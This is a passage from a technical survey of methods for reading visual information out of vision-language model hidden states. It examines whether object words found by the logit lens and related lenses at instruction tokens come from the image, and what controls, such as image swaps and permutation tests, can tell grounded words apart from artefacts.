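When Cho and Kim ranked only 176 object names instead of the full vocabulary, the share of image tokens with a correct word in first place rose from 2.03% to 40.44%. The hidden states and the order of the 176 names didn't change, so the entire improvement came from removing the other entries. Removing them is partly justified, because a patch can contain information about a dog even if "the" and a comma rank above "dog". The relevant test is whether the picture makes "dog" rank above "cat" and "bus".

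The 40.44% figure doesn't settle that. Cho and Kim counted a word as correct if it named an object anywhere in the photograph, so "dog" would be correct for a patch of sky if there was a dog elsewhere in the picture. People appear in roughly half of COCO's photographs, so a projection that put "person" first at every patch of every picture would score about 50%, more than the actual result. The actual word lists may well vary sensibly with the picture, as Cho and Kim's examples suggest. In those examples, which used a hand-picked vocabulary including "river", "mountain" and "tree", the top words matched the regions they came from.

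Cho and Kim's captioning method, ReVisiT, restricts the vocabulary differently. At each step, it keeps only the model's candidates for the next word, finds the image token whose probabilities over those words best match the model's own, and combines the two sets of probabilities. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 35.2% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53.8% to 50.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but rose from 48.0% to 52.6% in LLaVA-1.5-13B. The image tokens seem to contribute useful information in some models. However, the candidates come from the model's output, so a sensible word in ReVisiT's projection partly reflects what that output already depends on, which is the image, the prompt and the caption so far.

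Veikherman and colleagues control the restriction better by comparing a target word with its competitors in different parts of the picture. For each image token, their score is the share of competing words that rank below the target:

$$s = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-} \mathbf{1}\{\operatorname{rank}(u) > r\}$$

Here $T^-$ is the set of competing words, and $r$ is the best rank among the accepted forms of the target. They then trained a classifier on the scores from all layers to distinguish the region containing the object from the rest of the picture. A model that scores "person" highly everywhere gains no advantage on this test, because the score is just as high outside the region.

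The classifier's area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.90 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.81 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Using the highest raw probability of the object's name instead gave 0.53 and 0.58, little better than guessing. Restricting the vocabulary can therefore reveal real information about the picture, provided the test also includes places where the word shouldn't appear.

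An instruction token offers no such places, but a researcher can change the picture instead. Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the relevant object in photographs where LLaVA had answered wrongly. As the noise increased from 0 to 90%, the share of cases in which their method detected both the object and the correct attribute fell from 86.5% to 10.4%. The same edit could test the reading at "describe". If noise over the dog lowers the rank of "dog" at that token, and noise over an equally large area of sand doesn't, the reading depends on the part of the photograph that shows the dog.

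## What other than the image can put a visual word in the list?

At least six things other than the image can put a word like "dog" in the list for "describe". They need different controls because some of the words they add stay in the list when the image changes, while others disappear as a grounded word would.

### Predictions of the next word

The list for "the" in "Describe the image" favours words that could plausibly come next. "Scene" and "picture" are likely to follow "describe the" whatever the photograph shows. Neither word is in the prompt, and a reader looking at the beach photograph might count "scene" as a visual word.

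Predictions of the next token tend to dominate the list in the last layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly". At the word piece "ook", the Jacobian lens gave "orange" over a range of layers, but in the final layers it gave "edly", the rest of the word.

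At the final position, the next word begins the answer, and a model can begin a detailed answer without any image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details, including licence plate numbers, in over 60% of cases. With extra instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most models did this in 90 to 100% of cases. A visual word at the final position could therefore be the start of an invented description.

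Removing the image exposes words that don't depend on it, because "scene" roughly keeps its score while a grounded word loses some. The prompt must stay the same. Asadi and colleagues found that models did worse on benchmark questions when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a guess. Adding such a notice would also change the list, and that change couldn't be separated from the effect of removing the image.

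Cho and Kim applied this control to the 500 captions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had written. They removed the image tokens, ran the model over the same captions again, and recorded the highest score among present objects and the highest among absent objects at every token.

| Condition | Highest score, present objects | Highest score, absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 24.49 | 20.24 |
| Without the image | 21.83 | 22.66 |

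The image raised the scores of present objects and lowered those of absent ones enough to reverse their order. The comparison is imperfect because the captions still mentioned things in the photographs, so the text held some information about the images. Most kinds of object are also absent from any given photograph, so the highest score for an absent object is picked from a longer list of words.

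A change somewhere in the hidden state does not by itself show that a word is grounded. In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states at the final position with and without the image in ten models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hidden states diverged sharply starting at about layers 18 to 20 of 28 when the answer depended on the image. They also diverged, though less, when the model gave the same answer with or without the image. Some of the difference between these two cases is inevitable because the last hidden state determines the first word of the answer, so the layer where the cases separate is more informative.

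A word that stays in the list when the image is removed may still come from the image when the image is present. If a model calls a strawberry red with and without the photograph, it may have used the photograph in one case and its memory in the other. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image to find those that don't rest on visual evidence, but treats the comparison as only a proxy for this reason. The size of the change in a word's score is therefore more useful than whether the word stays in the top ten.

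### Associates of words in the prompt

In "Is there a lamp on the desk?", the list for the question mark could include "light" because of "lamp" and "chair" because of "desk". The definition of a visual word excludes "lamp" and "desk" because they are in the prompt, but it doesn't exclude words associated with them.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a concept can appear in the Jacobian lens output just because the prompt mentions it. While Claude models copied an unrelated sentence, a mention could make the concept appear almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it. Even an instruction to ignore the concept made it appear more often than with no instruction, when the rate was about zero. The concept appeared at words unrelated to it, so a prompt word can affect the lists for distant tokens as well as nearby ones.

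As a control, a researcher can ask the same question about a lamp for two photographs of a desk, one with a lamp and one without. If "light" ranks equally high for both, the question probably produced it. Removing the image would also reveal the question's influence, but a photograph without a lamp is a more normal input for the model.

The choice of absent object affects how hard the test is. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes POPE as picking absent objects at random, by how common they are, or by how closely they relate to the objects in the photograph. A lamp missing from a desk is a harder case than a lamp missing from a beach, because a desk makes a lamp more likely.

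### Things that usually appear together

A photograph of a plate on the grass can put "table" in the list even though there is no table in the picture. The word still depends on the image, so "table" would disappear along with "plate" if a researcher removed the photograph or replaced it with one of a street.

*When Language Overwrites Vision* tested such associations on photographs that contained a dining table but none of the things that often appear with one, like a person, a cup or a bottle. The unmodified model often named the missing things.

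Pictures of objects in unusual colours help separate what the image shows from what is usually true of the object. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2025) recoloured objects in 575 photographs, making strawberries blue, for example, and applied the logit lens at the final position of LLaVA-Next-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. When the question was "What color are most strawberries?", the usual colour became more probable in the middle to late layers, and the colour in the picture often overtook it only in the final layers.

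The blue strawberry shows that the model's memory can supply the word "red". Someone who projected those middle layers for an ordinary red strawberry would also find "red", and might think it came from the picture. In the colour task, the leading answer switched between the usual and the pictured colour at least once in 58% of LLaVA-Next's samples, 25% of Qwen2-VL's and 11% of Janus-Pro's.

The wording of the question matters a lot. When Golovanevsky and colleagues asked "What color is this strawberry?", the pictured colour was already ahead by the middle layers and usually stayed ahead. "Describe the image" is probably closer to this question than to one about strawberries in general, since it asks about the picture.

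The model's biases need not match what the average photograph shows. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. Taken together, diseases were more common in the answers than normal findings and refusals, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. People presumably ask about a skin photograph more often when something looks wrong. It therefore makes sense to consider what the prompt suggests, as well as which objects are common, when checking for such biases.

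### Words that score highly for every image

*When Language Overwrites Vision* found that the logit lens gave commas and articles for image patches, and attributes them to a component that image tokens share with text. According to the paper, training pulls image tokens towards the region where text vectors lie, and in the process they take on the model's general statistics of language.

To find the shared component, the paper takes the vectors of a large set of captions and calculates their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. The leading directions were nearly the same for several different collections of text. The paper then removes them from each image token:

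$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl((v-m)\cdot k_i\bigr)\,k_i$$

Here $v$ is the image token's vector, $m$ is the mean of the text vectors, and $k_1$ to $k_k$ are the leading directions. Removing the component brought out words such as "refrigerator" and made a linear classifier better at detecting objects from the image tokens in every layer. The classifier result is stronger evidence than a handful of selected patches that the component had obscured visual information.

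In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the removal lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 52.8% to 45.6%, but it also lowered the share of real objects that the captions mentioned, from 77.9% to 75.1%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer captions mentioned an absent object, and the share of real objects mentioned stayed about the same.

The method may not work for instruction tokens. A text component arguably doesn't belong in the token for an image patch of sky, but "describe" is itself text, so removing what it shares with other text might remove much of its ordinary content. Subtracting the average reading for the same token over many photographs seems safer, because it removes only what the photographs have in common.

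### Image tokens that nearly always give the same word

Chen and colleagues recorded the top word for each image token in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 500 COCO photographs. For a typical patch of a phone, the top word was nonsense in the early layers and "phone" after about layer 20. But for a few tokens, it was "kwiet" in nearly every layer. This is the start of "kwietnia", a Polish form of "April", and has nothing to do with the photographs.

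They call these inert tokens. To find them, they look for words that dominate a token's readings across layers, recur this way in many tokens, and appear in tokens that receive a lot of attention. Only about 1% of image tokens are inert, but over 75% of those are among the 5% that receive the most attention. Inert tokens lie in the background 79% of the time, compared with 69% for randomly chosen tokens. Blanking them out hardly changed the model's POPE score, so they seem to contribute little. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2-VL-7B and three other models.

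Some odd background tokens do hold information. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, 2026) read "outdoors" from a Qwen3-VL-8B background token that apparently held general information about the image.

If instruction tokens also attend to inert tokens, "describe" could take up a little of "kwiet" from them. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues measured attention from the words of the answer, not from the instruction. Fan and colleagues found the beginnings of Polish month names at LLaVA-1.5's final position in layer 6, which would fit this guess but could equally reflect a general tendency of Vicuna's early layers.

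Inert tokens are a good reason to swap images as well as remove them. A word that comes from an inert token should disappear when the image is removed, which makes it look grounded, but it should remain after a swap. The same is true of words such as "photo" that almost any image would put in the list.

### Early layers that use different coordinates

The logit lens produces a ranked list of words even if an early layer uses different coordinates from the last one. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 3 12B, the top words for image tokens were unrelated words such as "and" and "from" up to about layer 30. Their probabilities were close to zero, so their order meant very little. Veikherman and colleagues show a similar change for the patches of a plate, which gave "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards.

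Different coordinates could produce a false visual word as well as junk like "and", which is easy to dismiss. In the worked example, each hidden state has three numbers, and the second carries the information about the dog. Suppose an early layer stores that information in the third number instead. The hidden state of "describe" is then (2, 0, 1) with the photograph and (2, 0, 0) without it.

| Word | Word vector | Score with image | Score without image | Difference |
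|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| is | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| red | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The image contrast now picks out "red" and "is", although the photograph shows a dog and may contain nothing red. The dog changed the hidden state, but the unembedding matrix turned that change into the wrong word. Neither removing the image nor swapping it for a photograph without a dog would expose this mistake.

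To tell whether the image put "red" in the list, a researcher has to check over many photographs whether the word appears more often when something red is shown. Feucht and colleagues ran a test of this kind on image tokens. For each kind of object whose name is a single token, they took photographs that contained it and an equal number that didn't, and recorded the highest probability of its name at any image token. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-7B, the plain logit lens separated the two groups clearly only in late layers.

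However, the information was already there earlier. Feucht and colleagues built another lens from the attention heads that the models use to read text in pictures. With this lens, the groups were distinguishable at layer 0, before the language model's first layer. A poor early reading is therefore often due more to the lens than to the hidden state.

### How many matches would chance produce?

The remaining source of false visual words is the search itself. Suppose someone projects 20 instruction tokens after each of the 32 layers and keeps ten words per list. That makes 20 × 32 × 10 = 6,400 entries. If the photograph contains five objects with single-token names, and the entries were random draws from the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the expected number of matches would be

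$$6{,}400 \times \frac{5}{32{,}000} = 1$$

So even if the model never received the image, there would be one match per photograph on average, and about a 63% chance of at least one. If each object had four accepted names, the average would be four.

Real entries aren't random draws from the vocabulary, which contains many fragments and punctuation marks. Words such as "man" rank highly in many contexts and also fit many photographs, so the number of matches can be well above one. Entries also depend on each other because each layer only adds to the hidden state. A word in the list for layer 20 will often be in the list for layer 21 too, so one coincidence can produce ten matches in a row that look like separate pieces of evidence.

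*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses this kind of mistake across the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis tested many points without correcting for their number, so it found some that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a text model, with random weights. It compares many components of the model's hidden states with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and some correlations pass the usual threshold for significance even though the model has learned nothing.

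A permutation test deals with most of these problems. The researcher runs the same prompt on many photographs and counts how many annotated objects appear in the lists for their own photograph. Then the researcher shuffles the annotations, so that the lists for the dog photograph meet the objects from a kitchen, say, and counts again. With $L_n$ for the set of all words in the lists for photograph $n$, and $G_n$ for the names of its objects, the counts are

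$$T = \sum_{n=1}^{N} |L_n \cap G_n|, \qquad T_\pi = \sum_{n=1}^{N} |L_n \cap G_{\pi(n)}|$$

where $\pi$ is one random shuffle. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_\pi \ge T\}}{1 + B}$$

Suppose 100 photographs give 140 matches, 1,000 shuffles average 110 matches, and four of those shuffles reach 140. Then p is 5/1,001, or about 0.005, and roughly 30 of the 140 matches depend on pairing each list with its own photograph, though the test doesn't identify which 30.

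The shuffles leave every list unchanged, including the words that come up often and the repetitions across layers. If "man" is in the lists for all 100 photographs, it adds the same number of matches to every shuffle as to the real count, so it can't make the result significant. Because the matches are counted using sets, a word counts once per photograph, however many layers it appears in.

The test requires the same prompt for every photograph. Otherwise, questions about dogs would accompany photographs of dogs, and words repeated from the prompt would be counted as visual words. If the researcher picks the layer with the most matches, they must pick it again for each shuffle. The test also can't detect when a word comes from an association between objects. If plates and tables usually appear together, lists that contain "table" whenever there is a plate will match their own photographs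 better than shuffled ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the same analysis on something that can't contain the answer, such as a network with random weights or hidden states after a random rotation. The rotation would be easy to use here. It preserves the lengths of the hidden states and the distances between them, but they no longer line up with the word vectors. If the words projected from rotated states matched the photographs as often as those from the original states, the matches couldn't be evidence that the unembedding matrix recovers anything from the hidden states.

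In a related comparison, Feucht and colleagues used several lenses to locate objects in photographs. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the plain logit lens achieved an average overlap of 0.161 with the true regions, and a lens made from randomly chosen attention heads achieved 0.167. The logit lens had the higher average precision, 0.374 against 0.302. Random heads still have trained weights, so they are a tougher comparison than random numbers, but the overlap score alone would still give no reason to trust the logit lens.

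### Putting the same sentence before the image

In LLaVA-1.5, the causal mask prevents instruction tokens placed before the image from receiving any information about it. Any visual word in these tokens' lists must therefore come from something other than the image, even if it fits the image perfectly.

Moving the image after the text has the same effect on these tokens as deleting it, so their hidden states should be the same in both cases apart from rounding. The control therefore also checks the code. If swapping the photograph changes the list for an instruction that comes before the image, there is a mistake, such as a script that reads the wrong position because the image takes up 576 places.

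*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) instead uses a blank image to measure how the image influences hidden states. But a blank image still has image tokens, and some of them may be inert, so a word like "kwiet" could remain in the list with a blank image but disappear when the text comes first.

The text-first control has a few limits:

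- It doesn't work at the final position, which comes after the image in either order.
- It doesn't work in models with two-way attention, such as PaliGemma.
- It changes the image tokens. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that naming the right kind of object before the image made LLaVA-OneVision-7B's image tokens better for matching parts of objects between photographs, whereas naming the wrong kind didn't help. Only the instruction tokens are therefore safe to compare between the two orders.

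### Information that produces no word

The hidden state can contain information about the dog even when "dog" is not in the list, because that information may not raise the score of any vocabulary entry much.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates how much of a concept its own method, the Jacobian lens, captures. It takes Claude's hidden state after prompts of the form "Tell me about" a concept, subtracts the average for other concepts, and reconstructs the result from 16 of the lens's word directions, which account for only 6 to 7% of the variance. A list of words leaves out the other 93% or so, though that remainder isn't necessarily about the concept in any useful sense.

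The same paper describes a case where a model clearly uses information that doesn't appear in the lens. Claude was given a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, Claude correctly produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readings of the passage. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions. If multimodal models behave similarly, "dog" might be missing from the list when the prompt is "Describe the image" but appear when it is "What animal is this?", even though the same information about the photograph is available both times.

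Some things also have no name for the lens to return. *VLMs Need Words* compared pictures of things familiar to Gemma 3 12B, such as a star shape or a celebrity, with pictures of unfamiliar things. Beyond layer 30, the familiar things produced more distinctive sets of words. An unfamiliar shape may leave nothing recognisable in the list even if the image encoder captures it just as well.

The choice of lens makes a large difference. Averaged over 15 models, *LatentLens* found fitting descriptions for 68% of image tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. The cut-off also matters. At the 190 points where Qwen2.5-VL-7B named an absent object, Cho and Kim found a word for an object that was present among the 50 next most probable words in 63.2% of cases, and among the next 500 in 95.8%. The 95.8% is less impressive than it looks, because a model about to name an object will have many other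 objects among its top 500 candidates.

It helps to include a case where the reading should succeed. If "dog" doesn't appear even at the final position, just before the model answers "Dog", the lens or the code is probably faulty, and you can't conclude anything from the word's absence at "describe".

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are for an instruction token that normally follows the image in LLaVA-1.5. "Removed" means the researcher deletes the image tokens, and "swapped" means the researcher replaces the image with a photograph that doesn't show the thing the word names. "Stays" allows for small changes in score. The row for inert tokens assumes that instruction tokens take up words from inert tokens.

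| Source of the word | Image removed | Image swapped | Image moved after the text | Most useful extra test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded: "dog" from a photograph of a dog | Falls | Falls | Falls | Noise over the dog lowers it, noise over the sand doesn't |
| Next-word prediction: "scene" after "describe the" | Stays | Stays | Stays | Read a different token of the prompt |
| Associate of a prompt word: "light" from "lamp" | Stays | Stays | Stays | Take "lamp" out of the question |
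| Typical companion: "table" from a pictured plate | Falls | Falls, unless the new image also shows a plate | Falls | Show a plate on grass |
| High score everywhere: "a" or a comma | Stays | Stays | Stays | Subtract the average over many images |
| Inert image token: "kwiet" | Falls | Stays | Falls | Use a blank image |
| Different coordinates in an early layer: "red" from a dog | May fall | May fall | May fall | Compare many images with and without red things |
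| Chance match in a wide search | No consistent change | No consistent change | No consistent change | Permutation test |

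## Do other ways of reading hidden states agree?

Swapping the photograph tests whether a word depends on the image, but every list of words still comes from the same projection. If the unembedding matrix turns information about a dog into the word "red", it may do so for every photograph of a dog. Reading the same hidden state with another method could expose the mistake, if that method doesn't share the faulty step.

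Like the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens end by multiplying by the unembedding matrix. Their agreement with the logit lens is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from a method that never uses this matrix.

| Method | How it reads a hidden state | What it needs first | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Scores it against output words | Nothing | Image tokens, instruction tokens, final position |
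| Tuned lens | Applies a trained correction, then scores it against output words | Training for each layer | Image tokens, final position, text-only prompts |
| Jacobian lens | Applies its average effect on later states, then scores it against output words | An average over many prompts | Image tokens, final position, text-only prompts |
| LatentLens | Finds similar hidden states of words in sentences | A store of hidden states | Image tokens |
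| EmbedLens | Finds similar input embeddings | Nothing | Image tokens |
| Linear probe | Classifies it by one property | Labelled examples | Image tokens, final position |
| Concept dictionary | Splits it into a few known directions | A set of directions | Final position |
| V-LENS | Has the model draw it | Averages for each layer | Text-only prompts |

Almost none of the alternative readings come from a word such as "describe" placed after a photograph, so the comparison relies on other positions and on prompts without an image. Some of it may not carry over to instruction words that follow an image.

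### Mapping the hidden state forward first

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a hidden state before projecting it. Each layer has its own learned matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$:

$$\hat{h} = h + A_\ell h + b_\ell$$

Training adjusts them until the words projected from $\hat{h}$ have nearly the same probabilities as the model's final output at that token. This target can hide visual words. At "describe", the model's final output predicts "the", so a perfectly trained tuned lens would put "the" first in every layer, even if the hidden state also contained information about a dog. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens has a similar problem in text models, where it tends to show the final output too early and miss the intermediate steps.

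The target is even worse at image tokens, because the model never learned to predict a next word there. *LatentLens* tests four models with corrections trained on about 1.15 million image tokens. The share of image tokens with a fitting word rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one model and fell in the other three. In the model where the logit lens worked best, the share fell from 34.3% to 25.2%.

The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026, replaces the trained correction with a measured one. Suppose someone changes the hidden state of "describe" after layer 15 very slightly. The last-layer states of "describe" and of every later token will change a little too. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes these changes, and the lens averages it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

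$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; i,\; k \ge i}{\operatorname{mean}}\; \frac{\partial h_k^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_k^{L}$ is the last-layer state of the same token or a later one. To read a hidden state $h$, the lens multiplies it by this matrix before the usual projection:

$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h)\right)$$

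If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. The matrices need to be fitted only once, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes doing this with just 300 passages of 128 tokens.

The correction can fix the toy example in which an early layer stored the dog in the third number. The hidden state there was (2, 0, 1), and the logit lens wrongly raised the score of "red". If later layers usually move the third number into the second position, $J_\ell$ does the same and turns the state into (2, 1, 0). "Dog" then scores 3 and "red" scores 0.

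The average also covers later tokens, which matters especially for instruction tokens. At "describe", the logit lens mostly gives words that could come immediately next, while the Jacobian lens also gives words that the model might produce later, such as "dog" in its answer.

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last several layers but diverge in earlier ones, where the Jacobian lens still gives sensible words. The paper still calls the logit lens quite useful in practice and says it reveals much of the same structure. The paper offers little evidence on images. In one of its six illustrated prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises a face.

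Huang and Wang adapted the lens to multimodal models. There are so many image tokens that they would dominate a plain average over positions. Huang and Wang therefore average separately over image, text and template tokens, weight the three averages equally, and count only effects on text positions. A LessWrong post has also applied a Jacobian lens to LLaVA-1.5's image tokens.

The lens that Feucht and colleagues built from text-reading attention heads also translates an image token before projecting it. It presumably works because those heads already convert something visual into words, so it may not help much with a hidden state that began as the word "describe".

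### What the Jacobian lens misses

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can only return single tokens, so it still can't return "donut" if the tokenizer splits the word. Its readings are also noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, adds that they converge towards the model's output in the later layers and become uninformative there too. In a 32-layer model, the noisy part would end at about layer 11. If LLaVA-1.5 behaves like the Claude models, the lens would start to work partway through the main transfer of image content, which happens in about layers 9 to 15.

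Averaging over contexts also makes the lens miss some directions, though this is less obvious. Suppose a direction in the hidden state raises the score of "dog" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens doesn't detect it, however important it is in each context. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive this kind of preference formally, showing that the lens favours what they call coherent features, which later layers amplify consistently.

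This could affect visual words. If "describe" holds a summary of the image in a form that later tokens use only when there is an image, an average over text prompts might remove that summary. Huang and Wang's version is less likely to have this problem because they fit it on questions about images.

The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens can also be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two on Minerva-7B, a text model, by counting prompts in which each lens finds a word that the model suppresses in its answer. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts, including all 21 that the logit lens found. In the first 35% of the layers, six prompts were unique to the Jacobian lens and four to the logit lens, which the paper treats as noise. The difference in the deeper layers is also only four prompts, and if each disagreement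 were a coin flip, all four would favor the same lens one time in eight.

### Comparing with text instead of output words

LatentLens doesn't use the unembedding matrix. It runs about three million short captions through the language model and stores hidden states of their words from eight layers. It then finds the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to an image token's hidden state. For a patch of a church tower, the match might be "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

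This method looks for similar words rather than likely next words, so it avoids errors like the logit lens giving "potato" for the written word "couch" in a picture. At other patches the logit lens gave "Tomato", which was the next word in the picture. Someone checking the list against the picture would have counted that as a success, although the word belonged to a different patch.

The averages of 68% for LatentLens and 24% for the logit lens come from nine models trained for the study and six existing ones. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the top five words fitted the patch. A comparison with input embeddings scored 32%. With LatentLens, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B scored between 55% and 62%, while two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 33 to 35%.

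The judge was generous, since it accepted abstract associations and words for things elsewhere in the picture. In one of the paper's tests, the team trained a connector only to support answers of "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was. The share of tokens with a fitting word fell from 72% to 38%, and the words that still passed were a few generic ones like "upper", "background" and "outside". So a score of 38% is possible with words that reveal almost nothing about a particular picture.

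The captions also give LatentLens an advantage because they all describe visible scenes, while the logit lens draws from a vocabulary full of punctuation and word fragments. But the captions can't explain the whole difference, because LatentLens scored only about 12% with the same captions after 100 training steps, when the connector had learned very little. LatentLens is probably the better method for image tokens, but by a smaller margin than 68% to 24%.

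EmbedLens compares a hidden state with the model's input embeddings, again by cosine similarity. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) designed it in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* to separate what the connector supplies from what the language model adds. If an image token is already close to the embedding of "dog" before the first layer, the language model can't have added that information.

They conclude that much of an image's meaning is present at the input. About 60% of image tokens carry content specific to the image, and the rest are nearly the same for every picture. However, only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's box had the object's name among their five nearest words at the input, rising to about 10% after layer 7. Scores on their main measure can still be high because it counts an object as found if any image token gives its name. With 576 image tokens and five words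 each, LLaVA-1.5 has 2,880 chances per photograph to name an object.

This result seems to conflict with that of Kim and colleagues, who found mostly junk when they compared image tokens with input embeddings. They used a Qwen model, which may explain the difference. In *LatentLens*, the same comparison gave fitting words for 34 to 62% of image tokens in models built on OLMo, but for less than 20% in those built on Qwen2.

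LatentLens and EmbedLens support the same explanation of why input embeddings are a poor match. In most of the models, image tokens at the input resemble text hidden states from the middle layers more than those from the first layers. Fan, Tong and colleagues tested a similar idea without reading words from hidden states. They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that image tokens entered at layer 4, 5 or 6 instead of the first layer. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the normal model and between 52.9 and 53.3 for the retrained ones. Image tokens apparently don't need the early layers, which is good evidence that they arrive in a form suited to later ones.

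Neither method would work on "describe" without changes. At the input, the nearest embedding to "describe" is "describe" itself. Text tokens move away from their input faster than image tokens. In *LatentLens*, the similarity between a text token and its input often falls below 0.4 by layer 4, while image tokens often stay above 0.8 into the middle layers. Even so, the closest stored state would probably be "describe" in another sentence, or a similar verb. Subtracting the average state of "describe" over many photographs would remove most of what comes from the word itself and leave what is particular to this photograph.

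EmbedLens's main question also has a known answer here. The connector supplies nothing to "describe", so any image content must have arrived through attention.

### Probes and concept dictionaries

A linear probe learns from labelled examples where a property lies in the hidden state. To test for dogs, a researcher would collect the hidden state of "describe" for many photographs with and without dogs, and fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$:

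$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If the probe is accurate on new photographs, the hidden state contains information that separates the two groups. The vector $w$ can point in any direction, so the probe can use this information even if the unembedding matrix doesn't turn it into "dog". But a probe tests only for the distinction it was trained on, and it may rely on something associated with dogs, like leads or parks.

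Probes and word lists gave different results for LLaVA-1.5's early layers. At the final position, the probes in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* still detected animals after the prompts changed, while the word lists in *VisiPruner* contained junk and words for the task. The probes are better evidence of whether visual information is present, because the lists only show information that raises a particular word's score.

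A concept dictionary describes a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, each of which stands for a concept:

$$h - \mu \approx \sum_{k} a_k d_k, \qquad \text{with most } a_k = 0$$

Here $\mu$ is an average hidden state, $d_k$ is the direction for concept $k$, and $a_k$ is its strength. A sparse autoencoder, a common type of dictionary, learns the directions from a large number of hidden states. Someone then labels each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A direction could stand for "dog on a beach", which has no single token. But if the labels come from projecting the directions onto the vocabulary, they are subject to the same errors as the logit lens.

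Huang and Wang use the Jacobian lens's word directions as the dictionary at the final position, instead of learning one. They pick the word direction that best matches the hidden state, subtract its contribution and repeat on what remains, refitting the weights of all the chosen words at each step. For a bicycle, the first 15 words included "bicycle", "bike" and "road". With 25 words they also got "riders" and "handle", and with 35 "gravel" and "fork".

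These sets reconstructed the hidden state considerably better than sets containing only forms of the name, although fewer of their words were in the top ten. The top ten tends to contain near-duplicates such as "bike" and "bicycle", while the dictionary tends to select words that add something new. Using more words also brings in more associations. Huang and Wang note that the state might carry "riders" and "road" even if the bicycle stood against a blank background, so neither word would prove that the photograph shows a road.

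### How much information gets through a short list?

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information about an image is lost between the hidden states and the output scores. They used 2,400 computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, plus blurred and noisy versions, and asked three models for one-word replies to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained small neural networks to predict properties of the scene from the information available at the position that produces the reply.

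The results below are for LLaVA-1.6. The second and third kinds of input contain equally many numbers, about 66.

| Input to the network | Target's colour | Target's material | Target's size | Colours of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state from the best layer | 80% | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| Tuned-lens scores of the top two words in every layer | 72% | 68% | 79% | 64% |
| Final scores of the top 66 words | 79% | 71% | 78% | 73% |
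| Final scores of the top two words | 16% | 52% | 55% | 50% |
| Guessing | 12% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In practice, the top two words are "Yes" and "No", and their final scores contain almost no information about the sphere beyond the answer. But the scores of 66 words are nearly as informative about the sphere as the whole hidden state. They also contain information about objects the question didn't mention.

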